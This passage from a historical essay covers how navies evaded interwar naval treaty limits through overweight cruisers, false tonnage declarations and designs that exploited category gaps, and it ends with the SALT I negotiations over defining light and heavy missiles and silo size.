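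Italy and France could make more extensive changes, including adding thicker side armour and bigger guns, because their battleships were older. Brian Sullivan, in the same collection, says this gave Italy the legal basis to rebuild four ships of about 23,000 tons so thoroughly that they were almost modern battleships. He thinks Italy would have done better to spend the money on new ships.

### Cruisers above 10,000 tons

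Japan and Italy built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit even on the most favourable reading of the rules. The table compares three classes with that limit. All figures are in the treaty's tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Class | Declared or designed standard displacement | Actual standard displacement | Excess over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myoko (Japan) | 10,000 declared | 11,250 to 11,633 | 12.5 to 16.3 per cent |
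| Takao (Japan) | 9,690 designed | about 12,600, estimated | about 26 per cent |
| Zara (Italy) | 10,000 declared | 11,683 | 16.8 per cent |

The lower figure for the Myoko class comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, and the higher one from the encyclopedia article *Myōkō-class cruiser*. The Zara figure is for one ship of the class, the Gorizia, and comes from Military Wiki.

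The Takao figure is much less certain. Wikipedia's *Japanese cruiser Takao* lists a full load of 15,250 tons, which is 5,560 tons more than the designed standard displacement. On the Gorizia, a ship of similar size, fuel and other exempt weights account for 2,618 tons. Subtracting the same amount from the Takao's full load gives a standard displacement of about 12,600 tons. The true figure could be several hundred tons lower, because the two navies may have defined full load differently and the Takao may have carried more fuel. Even so, fuel cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between the design and the finished ship.

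### Mistakes, additions and false declarations

A cruiser could exceed the limit because its designers underestimated its weight, because the navy added equipment during construction, or because the navy intended to break the limit from the start. The first two causes both applied to the Myoko class, and enough figures survive to estimate roughly how much of the excess came from each.

Japanese designers used "trial displacement", the weight of a ship with two-thirds of its fuel and other supplies. They planned a trial displacement of 11,850 metric tons for the Myoko class, which according to Weapons and Warfare put the design at the treaty limit. During construction, the navy replaced the twin torpedo tubes with triple ones and added deckhouses for more living space. The Naval General Staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons, so it knew the ships would exceed the limit.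 The Nachi, the first ship completed, displaced 13,338 metric tons on its trials.

The total excess over the original design was therefore 1,488 metric tons. The staff had knowingly added about a third of it, and the other 988 tons exceeded the revised estimate. If the original design was exactly 10,000 tons by the treaty's measure, and the treaty counted all the excess weight, the finished ship displaced about 11,460 tons by that measure, between the two published figures.

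The 988-ton error is about 8 per cent of the revised estimate. That does not prove bad faith, since the Pensacola class missed its target by 9 per cent in the other direction. But the American builders had worked with a safety margin, unlike the Japanese. *Myōkō-class cruiser* attributes the excess to the demand to fit as much as possible into the ship. Designers under that pressure have a reason to accept optimistic estimates, and a deliberately low estimate looks the same on paper as an honest mistake.

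The evidence of intent is stronger for the Zara class, which were among the best-protected heavy cruisers of the 1930s. According to a history of the ships reproduced on the website Trovestar, Italy could give them such heavy armour only by violating the treaty. The Gorizia was 1,683 tons overweight, which is about what a six-inch belt and a two-inch deck would weigh, based on the rough figures for the Pensacola. A mistake in the calculations is therefore not a convincing explanation for the excess.

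The treaty required each navy to rate a finished ship at its actual standard displacement, not the figure in the plans. Japan had the Nachi's trial results by the time it completed the ship in November 1928, so it knew the ship was overweight. Declaring 10,000 tons after that concealed a breach, even if most of the extra weight was accidental.

An overweight ship did not always violate a treaty, however. Naval Gazing's author says in the comments on his article that basically all the treaty-era battleships were overweight when they entered service. By then the war had begun and the limits had lapsed, so their navies were free to add equipment.

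Historians have disagreed about whether the parties kept the naval treaties. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by a California college, concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the Washington and London treaties, and that the evidence did not support the charge, made at the Nuremberg trials, that Germany had built battleships above its agreed limit. Later accounts contradict both findings. Naval Gazing's article on interwar diplomacy describes "extensive cheating" by Japan, Italy and Germany, and the displacement of the German battleship Bismarck is usually given as more than 40,000 tons, against a limit of 35,000.

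The 1968 study concluded more generally that treaties with elaborate inspection, above all the Treaty of Versailles that disarmed Germany, had more recorded violations than treaties that relied on good faith. It attributed the difference to consent, since states broke terms that victors had imposed on them and kept terms they had negotiated. That may be partly right, but the overweight cruisers undermine the comparison. Allied inspectors in Germany recorded the violations they found, whereas nobody was in a position to check the weight of a Japanese cruiser. A treaty without inspection will tend to have few recorded violations whether or not the parties comply.

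### Why nobody could prove it

The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found no sign that the negotiators of any interwar naval treaty had considered them. At Versailles, the United States and Britain had already rejected international control in favour of leaving each country responsible for its own compliance. Governments relied on naval attachés, officers stationed at embassies abroad, to report on other fleets.

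The treaty did require notification, but mainly for the biggest ships. For each new capital ship or aircraft carrier, a government had to tell the other parties the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline). It had to report the same details for any warship its yards built for a country outside the treaty, but not for its own cruisers, so Britain would have had to report a cruiser built for Chile but not the same ship built for the Royal Navy. The 1930 London treaty extended notification to smaller warships, and the 1936 treaty required the parties to exchange technical details at least four months before laying a keel, but the builder still supplied the numbers in every case.

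Checking them from outside was difficult. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. An observer can therefore multiply a ship's length, beam and draught, reduce the result to allow for the curved shape of the hull, and divide by 35. For a hull 600 feet long and 60 feet wide that sits 19.5 feet deep and fills half of the surrounding box, this gives:

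600 × 60 × 19.5 × 0.5 ÷ 35 ≈ 10,030 tons

The observer has to guess the hull's shape below the waterline. If it fills 55 per cent of the box instead of 50, the estimated displacement rises by about 1,000 tons. Draught is easier to see but hard to interpret, because the limit exempted fuel to be fair to navies with long distances to cover. A hull of this size sinks an inch for about every 60 tons added, so a ship 1,500 tons overweight sits 25 inches too deep. But the 2,430 tons of oil in a Myoko-class cruiser would change its draught by more than 40 inches. An attaché watching from a quay could not distinguish an illegal ship with half-empty tanks from a legal one with full tanks unless he knew how much fuel was on board.

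Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting false draughts before the cheating became obvious. All three classes in the table had a smaller excess than that.

### What governments suspected

The best-documented discovery was accidental. In August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, an aviation fuel explosion off Spain damaged the bow of the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval personnel there could easily tell that the ship was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared. They told their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Italy.

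The timing probably explains much of his silence. The Washington treaty was due to expire at the end of that year, because Japan had given notice in 1934. A protest would have accused Italy of breaking limits that had only four months left, and nobody could have made the ships lighter without removing their armour. Britain also wanted better relations with Italy after the crisis over Ethiopia, and the two governments signed an agreement on the Mediterranean the following January.

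American suspicion of Japan centred on the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which hardly any foreigners could visit. From the late 1920s, Americans feared that Japan was secretly fortifying them. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, naval officers rarely complained of lacking the information to judge compliance except on this question, and officers who had scorned the idea of inspection gradually came to want it. The study found nothing in Japanese records to support the suspicion. Even so, according to the study, the belief helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep its promises. If the study is right about the islands, Americans were worried about a violation that had not happened, while Japan's cruisers were over the limit.

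Even a government with firm proof of a violation would have had few options. The Washington treaty provided no court or graduated penalties. By tradition, a violation by one party released the others once they detected it, so the main remedy was to abandon the limits. Britain and the United States would then have had to pay for a new naval race in response to an excess of 1,000 or 2,000 tons per ship.

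Inspectors alone would not have solved that problem. Allied commissions in Germany measured violations of the Versailles treaty with what the 1968 study calls "remarkable accuracy", but could not compel the Germans to correct them. The final sanction was to occupy German territory. Britain in particular often thought this too drastic for the offence, and the Allies increasingly let violations pass.

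## Warships designed for the gaps between treaty categories

A navy that wanted more than its allowance could, without lying about a ship's weight, design the ship to fall on the side of a category boundary where the limit was looser or absent. The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 created several new boundaries of this kind by limiting the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the Washington treaty had left unlimited.

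### The London treaty of 1930

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, defines a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that is more than 1,850 tons or has a gun above 5.1 inches. It divides cruisers into two sub-categories by gun calibre. Those with a gun above 6.1 inches (155 millimetres) are usually called heavy cruisers and the rest light cruisers, although the division does not depend on weight.

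| Category | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) | 60 per cent |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70 per cent |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70 per cent |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100 per cent |

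France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but did not accept these totals. The split settled the dispute between Britain and the United States that had caused the 1927 Geneva conference to fail, since each got more of the type it preferred. The United States could also replace any of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light ones, so a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns counted as about one and a half times its weight in ships with 6-inch guns.

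The new boundary left one ambiguity, which the parties settled before any navy could exploit it. Navies could replace old ships only within the same "category", but the treaty did not specify whether that meant all cruisers or each of the two kinds separately. The United States wrote to Japan and Britain in May and June 1930, and both agreed that a navy could replace an old light cruiser only with another light cruiser.

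Under the treaty, a light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one, up to 10,000 tons, and could carry any number of guns.

### Mogami and Brooklyn

Japan had the strongest motive to use these gaps. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the Japanese cabinet had resolved to demand 70 per cent of American tonnage, both in auxiliary ships overall and in heavy cruisers. Japan came within a quarter of a percentage point of the overall target but fell well short in heavy cruisers. According to a newspaper account relayed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the Naval Staff, complained to the prime minister about the 60 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers. Japan had already used up its heavy cruiser allowance, so any further large cruisers would have to be light ones.

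Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers (1935)* describes how the Japanese naval staff divided the remaining tonnage. Through various lawful transfers, Japan could build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936. The staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900. The first four, the Mogami class, were each to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, a speed of 37 knots, and magazines protected against 8-inch shells. The requirements also called for triple turrets that the navy could quickly replace with twin 8-inch ones.

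No shipyard could fit all this into 8,500 tons. The designers used welding to lighten the hull as far as they could, but the design still came to about 9,500 tons in 1931. When the Royal Navy's chief designer was told the published figure in 1935, he reportedly remarked that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. A light cruiser of 9,500 tons was legal, but the false declaration mattered because total tonnage was also limited. At their true design weight, the four ships would have used 38,000 tons of the allowance instead of 34,000, leaving too little for the other two.

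Each Mogami-class cruiser's fifteen guns were lawful and took full advantage of the treaty, which restricted calibre but not number. The declared tonnage concealed a breach. The provision for bigger turrets used a gap in the definition, which classified a ship by the gun it was "carrying", not the gun it was ready to carry.

Because the design was overloaded, the first ship's hull deformed even in slight seas during trials. After repairs, the Mogami and her sister Mikuma met a typhoon soon after entering service and suffered such serious damage that the navy stopped work on the other two ships. It replaced welds with rivets where the stress was greatest, strengthened the hulls and added large bulges for stability. These changes raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons and cut the speed to 35 knots. Japan had no fully sound ship of the class until October 1937, six years after laying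 down the first.

In 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired, all four received ten 8-inch guns each. The first two now displaced about 12,400 tons, over 40 per cent more than Japan had declared. A Japanese 6.1-inch shell weighed about 56 kilograms and an 8-inch shell about 126, so the weight of a full salvo rose from 840 to 1,260 kilograms. The smaller guns fired somewhat faster, which offset part of this gain, but the heavier shells could pierce thicker armour at longer range.

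The United States built the other large light cruisers of the period, the Brooklyn class, with fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. They are often described as a reply to the Mogamis, and the number of guns supports this. But the US Navy had its own reasons for wanting big ships. Papers Past's *NAVAL DISPUTE*, a report from December 1933, describes a department that had reluctantly given up its demand for more 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns and then "hit upon the ingenious project" of putting 6-inch guns on ships of that size. Because calibre was limited, the obvious thing to increase was the number of guns. If the U.S. Naval Institute's critic of treaty cruisers was right that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch one, a Brooklyn could fire three to five times as many shells a minute as an American heavy cruiser with nine guns.

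Much of the disadvantage fell on Britain. It had cut its stated requirement from 70 cruisers to 50, which left about 35 light cruisers to share 192,200 tons, or about 5,500 tons each. It had been building ships of roughly that size in the hope that other countries would do the same. In November 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, told Parliament that they had not done so (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 November 1933 vol 281 cc737-8*). Britain would replace that year's planned cruisers, one of 7,250 tons and three of 5,400, with two of about 9,000 and one of about 5,200. The total tonnage hardly changed, but the navy got three ships instead of four. Monsell conceded that Japan and the United States were "fully entitled" to build ships of the size they planned.

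The new limit on total tonnage was supposed to favour small cruisers, but it didn't, because no navy wanted its cruisers to be individually weaker than a rival's. Even Britain, which needed the most cruisers, accepted fewer so that each could match a rival's.

### Ryujo, a carrier below the line

The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. A smaller ship that carried aircraft did not count toward Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit or any other tonnage limit. Japan laid down the Ryujo in November 1929 to use this exemption. The design called for about 7,900 tons, a single hangar, and no armour beyond some plating beside the machinery and magazines.

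The 1930 treaty ended the exemption five months later. Article 3 defined a carrier as a surface warship, "whatever its displacement", built exclusively to carry, launch and land aircraft, so Ryujo's tonnage would now count against Japan's 81,000-ton limit. The exemption had encouraged Japan to build a carrier too small to be efficient, and once it ended, the navy had a strong reason to carry as many aircraft as possible per ton.

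While the ship was still on the slipway, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it was to store, to 48, which required a second hangar on top of the first. This raised the hull's height above the water amidships from 4.6 metres to 14.9, though the hull was narrow and had been designed for the lower height. The finished ship was barely stable in rough seas and could operate only 37 aircraft at once. Within a year or so of its completion in May 1933, it returned to the dockyard, where the navy added ballast and bulges, strengthened the keel, and removed two of the six twin gun mountings to save weight high up. In September 1935 a typhoon flooded the hangar and damaged the bridge and flight deck, and the ship was refitted again.

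By 1936 Ryujo displaced about 10,400 tons, almost a third more than planned, so she would have counted as a carrier even under the old definition. She was still useful, and her aircraft fought over China and the Philippines before American carrier aircraft sank her in August 1942. But Japan never completed another carrier of this type.

The new definition dropped the weight threshold and relied on what a ship was designed for. This created a different problem, because cruisers could have flight decks too. Under Article 3, a landing deck did not make a cruiser a carrier unless the ship was designed exclusively as one. To keep this exception from undermining the rule, the negotiators limited cruisers with landing decks to a quarter of each navy's cruiser tonnage. For the United States, that was almost 81,000 tons, or eight ships of the largest size. The US Navy studied a flight-deck cruiser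 but never built one.

### The 600-ton exemption and the Tomozuru

Article 8 of the London treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons from all limits. It also exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons, but only if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches, and a speed of no more than 20 knots. These conditions prevented navies from passing off destroyers as exempt ships. They also defined exactly what an exempt ship could have, and the US Navy designed its two Erie-class gunboats to these limits, at 2,000 tons, with four 6-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots.

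Ships below 600 tons faced no such conditions, so a navy could arm them however it liked. Kobayashi explains in *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* that the Japanese navy had wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers but cancelled it because of the limit on total tonnage. It instead ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats to do the same work near the Japanese coast. Each was to have three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 3,000 miles. Weapons took up 22.7 per cent of the displacement, according to Navypedia, which compares the armament to that of some destroyers.

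The builders used light alloys and welding, and cut the weight of engines and weapons where they could. A weight check after the first boat's launch in April 1933 showed that it was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials that autumn, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns as too dangerous. After the yard added bulges to the sides, the boat passed its turning trials and a test in heavy weather, and the navy accepted the class.

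The third boat, Tomozuru, entered service on 24 February 1934. She capsized in a gale in the early hours of 12 March while returning to the naval base at Sasebo from a night exercise. A hundred men died and sixteen survived. The court of inquiry attributed the capsizing to insufficient stability. Kobayashi blames both the officers who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed to fit them.

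In *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru*, Kojima (2021) reconstructed the hull from surviving drawings to test that verdict. Stability rules compare the energy that wind and waves put into a roll with the energy the hull can absorb before it capsizes. With the wind and sea behind her and to one side, as they were on her course home, Tomozuru could absorb 9.7 units against a demand of 8.0, so she should have survived. With the wind directly on her side, she could absorb only 8.1 units against a demand of 8.6, and she could capsize. Investigators had found her rudder turned 32.5 degrees, an extreme angle for a boat trying to hold a straight course. Kojima concluded that she probably broached, meaning that a wave from behind swung her round until she lay side-on to the sea.

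In his analysis, the decision to run for home in such a sea was partly to blame, but so was the design. The margins were small in both cases. Kojima also cites a stability index that should have been at least 1.0 but was 0.483 for this boat.

The Japanese navy had believed it could get a destroyer's performance from 600 tons. It now reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and drew up modifications ship by ship. The yards carried out most of them in 1934 and 1935. The changes to Ryujo and to the Mogamis' superstructures were part of this programme. The consequences of one exemption therefore extended to ships in other categories, because the navy had been asking too much of all its designers.

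### Germany's armoured ships

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany six old battleships and six light cruisers, and set separate limits on the replacements for each type. In the text reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, Article 190 allows a replacement "armored ship" of 10,000 tons or light cruiser of 6,000 tons once the old ship is twenty years old. The article does not define displacement, and the Washington powers did not agree on a standard way of measuring it until three years later.

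The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new battleships to 10,000 tons, which was meant to leave it with slow coastal vessels, but it did not limit the calibre of their guns. Germany was also not a party to the Washington treaty, so it could put battleship guns on a ship the size of a cruiser. Members of that treaty could do the same only by using up some of their battleship tonnage.

The Deutschland, laid down in 1929, had six 11-inch guns. Diesel engines gave her a speed of 26 knots and a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Her salvo weighed 1,800 kilograms, about twice that of a British Kent-class cruiser, and she was faster than the battleships of the time. Only a few battle cruisers were both stronger and fast enough to catch her. The British press called her and her two sisters "pocket battleships".

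Weapons and Warfare attributes the ships' thin armour to the displacement limit. Their side belt was only about 3 inches thick. They were also more than 5 knots slower than the Kents, so those cruisers could outrun them to avoid a fight.

Even with thin armour and welded hulls, the class exceeded 10,000 tons. Deutschland's standard displacement was about 10,600 tons. NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* estimates that the third ship displaced 14,000 tons, but that is close to the class's weight with full fuel and should not be compared directly with the limit. When a member of Parliament asked about the ships in February 1929, the British Admiralty's spokesman replied that it had only press reports and that nothing in them was inconsistent with the Treaty of Versailles, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1929 vol 225 cc1106-7* (1929).

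Designs this close to a limit were expensive. A 1931 article in Papers Past reports that Germany's 6,000-ton cruisers, built to the lower of the two Versailles limits, cost far more than Britain's 10,000-ton ships. France responded to the Deutschland with the Dunkerque, a fast 26,500-ton battleship designed to hunt such ships. In December 1939, one heavy and two light cruisers damaged the Graf Spee off the River Plate so badly that her captain took refuge in Montevideo and then scuttled her. Her guns had crippled the heavy cruiser, but her armour, which the limit had kept thin, did not protect her well enough against three opponents at once.

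### Ships that could change category

A ship designed for one treaty category could be altered to fit another. The Mogamis were light cruisers in 1935 and heavy cruisers by 1940. NavWeaps notes that the navy altered the design of the next class, the Tone, during construction and completed the ships with 8-inch guns. The two Tones and four Mogamis raised Japan's heavy cruisers from the twelve allowed in 1930 to eighteen, the number the treaty had allowed the United States.

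Convertible design mostly saved the navy time. The Mogami took 45 months to build. The yards rearmed all four ships of the class in a little over a year, between January 1939 and April 1940, while a rival that started a new heavy cruiser in response would have needed about three years. The rival also couldn't easily see the preparations, because the important features, such as the size of the turret openings, were inside the hull.

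A change of armament also takes time to become known. An American recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) lists a ship that matches the Mogami class at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated", with ten 8-inch guns. The Americans knew about the guns by October 1942, but by then they had been at war with Japan for ten months. Their weight estimate was too high if it meant standard displacement.

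The 1930 negotiators understood that a converted warship could be returned to combat use, and many of their rules for disposing of surplus warships required steps meant to be hard to reverse. A navy that kept an old hull as a hulk, for example, had to wreck the propeller shafts and turbines beyond repair. The rules for training ships were less strict. Japan could keep the battle cruiser Hiei as a training ship if it removed her side armour amidships, at least one of her four turrets and enough boilers to cut her speed to 18 knots. All of these could be put back, and after Japan left the treaties, its navy restored her to full fighting condition, as Naval Gazing notes.

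No equivalent rule applied to new ships. The drafters could have limited the size of a light cruiser's turret openings, or the weight its structure could support, but either rule would have required governments to share plans they regarded as secret.

### The treaty of 1936

The second London treaty, signed on 25 March 1936, dealt with the gaps more radically. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces its text. The parties agreed that until 1943 they would build no cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches or displacements above 8,000 tons, and no capital ships below 17,500 tons except a class of coastal ships of up to 8,000 tons. This left a band of 9,500 tons between the largest new cruiser and the smallest new battleship in which they could build only carriers and unarmed or lightly armed auxiliaries.

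| Earlier design | Category in 1936 | New ships of this kind before 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington cruiser with 8-inch guns | light surface vessel with guns above 6.1 inches | none |
| Mogami or Brooklyn | light surface vessel above 8,000 tons | none |
| Deutschland | capital ship below 17,500 tons | none |
| Ryujo | aircraft carrier of any size | allowed up to 23,000 tons, with advance notice |
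| Chidori | light surface vessel below 3,000 tons | allowed, with advance notice |

A small false declaration or a refit can take a ship across a single line at 10,000 tons, but an empty band between categories is much harder to cross. No navy could turn an 8,000-ton cruiser into a 17,500-ton battleship by changing its turrets, or lawfully explain a ship of 12,000 tons. Designers still worked close to the upper limit for cruisers. Britain's next large class, the Fiji, carried twelve 6-inch guns on a nominal 8,000 tons.

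In January 1936, Davis reported the reasoning behind the ban's six-year term to Washington in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. During a ban of only three years, a navy might put off building cruisers and then resume with large ones. Few could wait six years, so every navy would commit itself to the smaller type. Also, no Japanese heavy cruiser would be due for replacement until 1943.

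The treaty's second remedy was the four months' advance notice of each design. The 1930 treaty had required only a few particulars of a cruiser, and only after work on it began. The details exchanged now included designed speed, horsepower and the number of guns, and if a government made an important change to the plans before construction, the four months started again. Each party also had to announce a yearly building programme and give four months' notice of any alteration that would move a finished ship into a different category. Japan later made this kind of alteration to the Mogamis. The treaty required notice of such alterations but did not clearly forbid them.

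Japan never accepted the treaty, and Italy did not sign it. Japan had left the conference in January 1936 after demanding a common upper limit for all navies in place of the old 5:5:3 ratio. Norman Davis, the American delegate, told the Senate that equal numbers would have given Japan superiority in practice because the United States had more to defend (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Only Britain and the United States were willing to keep limits on total tonnage, so the treaty had none. Davis thought that its looser terms might make it last longer than its predecessors.

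Without limits on total tonnage, navies no longer needed some of the old tricks, such as building a destroyer on a 600-ton hull to keep it out of the count. But this also meant that the remaining limits worked only if other powers kept to them. Article 25 allowed a party to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them.

Japan refused the new 14-inch limit on battleship guns in March 1937, as the Foreign Secretary confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937), so the limit reverted to 16 inches. In February 1938 Japan declined to reveal its building plans, arguing in a note quoted in a chronology on ibiblio that exchanging information would not produce fair disarmament without limits on quantity. The State Department privately admitted in Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*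 (1938) that it had no "completely convincing evidence" on which to invoke Article 25, but Britain and the United States invoked it anyway that spring. According to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, Britain explained in its note that it had to treat the reports of oversized battleships as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

The inference was correct, because Japan had laid down the Yamato in November 1937 with 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons, well over the treaty limit of 35,000. On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. When the Japanese navy replaced the Mogamis' guns the following year, it fitted some of the old 6.1-inch turrets to the Yamato and her sister ship.

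## SALT I and the Soviet SS-19 missile

The naval treaties defined their categories in tons and inches, so governments could dispute a cruiser's weight but not the limit. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which opened in 1969, led to the Interim Agreement, signed by Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones, but gave no figure to separate the two. In 1975 the Soviet Union put its first SS-19s on alert. They had about one and a half times the volume of the SS-11s they replaced.

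Parties can agree on the clear cases even when a treaty leaves a category undefined. Both governments treated the Soviet SS-9 as heavy and the SS-11 as light, so nobody could lawfully convert an SS-11 silo to hold an SS-9. The missing definition matters for a weapon that falls between the two, and a government already designing one has a strong incentive to leave the category undefined.

### Why Washington feared heavy missiles

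American officials worried about the throw-weight of large missiles, which is the weight a missile can deliver on its trajectory, including the warheads and the parts that release and guide them. A missile with more throw-weight can carry bigger warheads or more of them. The number of warheads mattered more once engineers had developed MIRVs, sets of warheads on one missile that can each go to a separate target.

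The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, more than the 1,618 ICBMs the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union. It would take only 334 missiles with six warheads each, or 200 with ten. An attacker with MIRVs could therefore hope to destroy several missiles for each one it fired. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Defense Department's official history, points out that this favours whoever strikes first.

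James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, thought the Soviet lead in throw-weight would gradually undermine the nuclear balance. His department feared that a surprise attack on Minuteman would leave the president with submarine missiles that could not destroy Soviet silos. The president could still attack Soviet cities, but the Soviets could then destroy American cities with their remaining missiles.

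Others in Washington doubted this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 1972 that a successful first strike with the SS-9, then the only Soviet missile able to threaten a Minuteman silo, would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The Air Force, which operated the Minutemen, considered the danger grossly exaggerated. National Security Council staff argued that American submarines would deter an attack even if every silo were vulnerable.

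The Interim Agreement did not limit MIRVs. The United States was ahead in them, and the Defense Department history describes the larger Soviet allowance of missiles as compensation for this and other American leads. So Washington, like Moscow, wanted to keep something that the missile count left out.

### What the agreement limited

The agreement, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement*, froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for five years. Article II contained the rule on light and heavy missiles. Article IV allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles, subject to the other articles.

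Two further documents covered silo size. In an agreed statement, the heads of the two delegations declared that during modernisation the dimensions of silo launchers "will not be significantly increased". The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, then stated that this wording allowed an increase of no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions". His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this was also the Soviet understanding.

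All these rules apply to launchers, so a limit on the silo was the only agreed restraint on how much a light missile could grow. From about 1966, American planners had shifted from limits on missiles to limits on launchers because American intelligence could monitor a silo more easily than the missile inside it. Sidney Graybeal, who served on the American delegation and later represented the United States on the body that handled compliance, gave this explanation in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

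### The bargaining in Moscow

The American delegation had first sought a limit on the volume of the missile itself. When that failed, Nixon raised the problem with Brezhnev, probably on 23 May. He said that without a limit, a critic in the Senate could say that modernisation would let the Soviet Union double the size of a missile. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon proposed to ban any increase in silo size and add an American statement that missiles would not grow significantly, with "significantly" defined as 15 per cent.

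Brezhnev disliked a statement by one side because, he said, it would look like "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in ...". He instead offered a joint rule that neither silos nor missiles could grow significantly. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, restated this as a limit on the volume of both. Brezhnev said he could agree if they defined "significantly", asked whether it meant 5 per cent or 10, and promised to consult his colleagues about the figure. He summed up twice, including missiles as well as silos both times.

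Two days later, the negotiators were discussing silos and no longer missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Kissinger's meetings on 25 May with the Soviet Foreign Minister, Andrei Gromyko, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy head of government who oversaw the arms industry. Kissinger began by accepting a Soviet sentence barring any increase in silo size. Gromyko then offered what he called a concession, that silo size would not be "substantially increased". "No, we don't want your concession," Kissinger replied. He complained that the Soviets were withdrawing from an agreed position, and asked whether they would accept a limit of 10 to 15 per cent on any increase. Gromyko said that in general they would.

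A flat ban on enlarging silos would have been awkward for the SS-19, which needed wider silos than the SS-11. That may explain why the Soviets backed away from their own wording, though the record doesn't include a reason.

The negotiators spent most of the day arguing about old submarines. When they met again at 11.30 that night, Kissinger proposed keeping the word "significantly" and defining it as 10 to 15 per cent in an agreed interpretation. Gromyko called this extremely complicated. Smirnov asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ per cent. He also recalled that the Americans had proposed several versions, some in cubic metres and some in percentages. Kissinger replied that the United States had "not insisted on the volume limitation" and would be satisfied with some figure for silos. The meeting ended at 12.32 a.m. with nothing settled and no prospect of a signing before Sunday.

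The Soviets conceded later that day, and the leaders signed on the Friday after all. Kissinger got the percentage limit he wanted, but it applied only to silos. The two governments came closest to such a limit on missiles when Brezhnev accepted one orally, and the American side does not seem to have pressed him on it again.

In place of an agreed definition, the Americans had prepared a unilateral statement, which would record their own reading of the treaty without binding the Soviet Union. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, told the White House that he would make the statement. A telegram of 23 May already contained the wording, and he delivered it on the day of the signing. In it, the United States expressed regret that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition, and said it would regard as heavy any ICBM with "a volume significantly greater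 than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

Even this statement contained no figure, only the word "significantly", which the two governments had just spent three days trying to define for silos. Graybeal later described the American threshold as 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11.

### What 15 per cent allows

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Increasing only the diameter by 15 per cent multiplies the volume by 1.15², or 1.32. If the depth also increases by 15 per cent, the factor is 1.15³, or 1.52.

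| Permitted increase | Increase in silo volume |
| --- | --- |
| 15 per cent in depth only | 15 per cent |
| 15 per cent in diameter only | 32 per cent |
| 10 per cent in both | 33 per cent |
| 15 per cent in both | 52 per cent |

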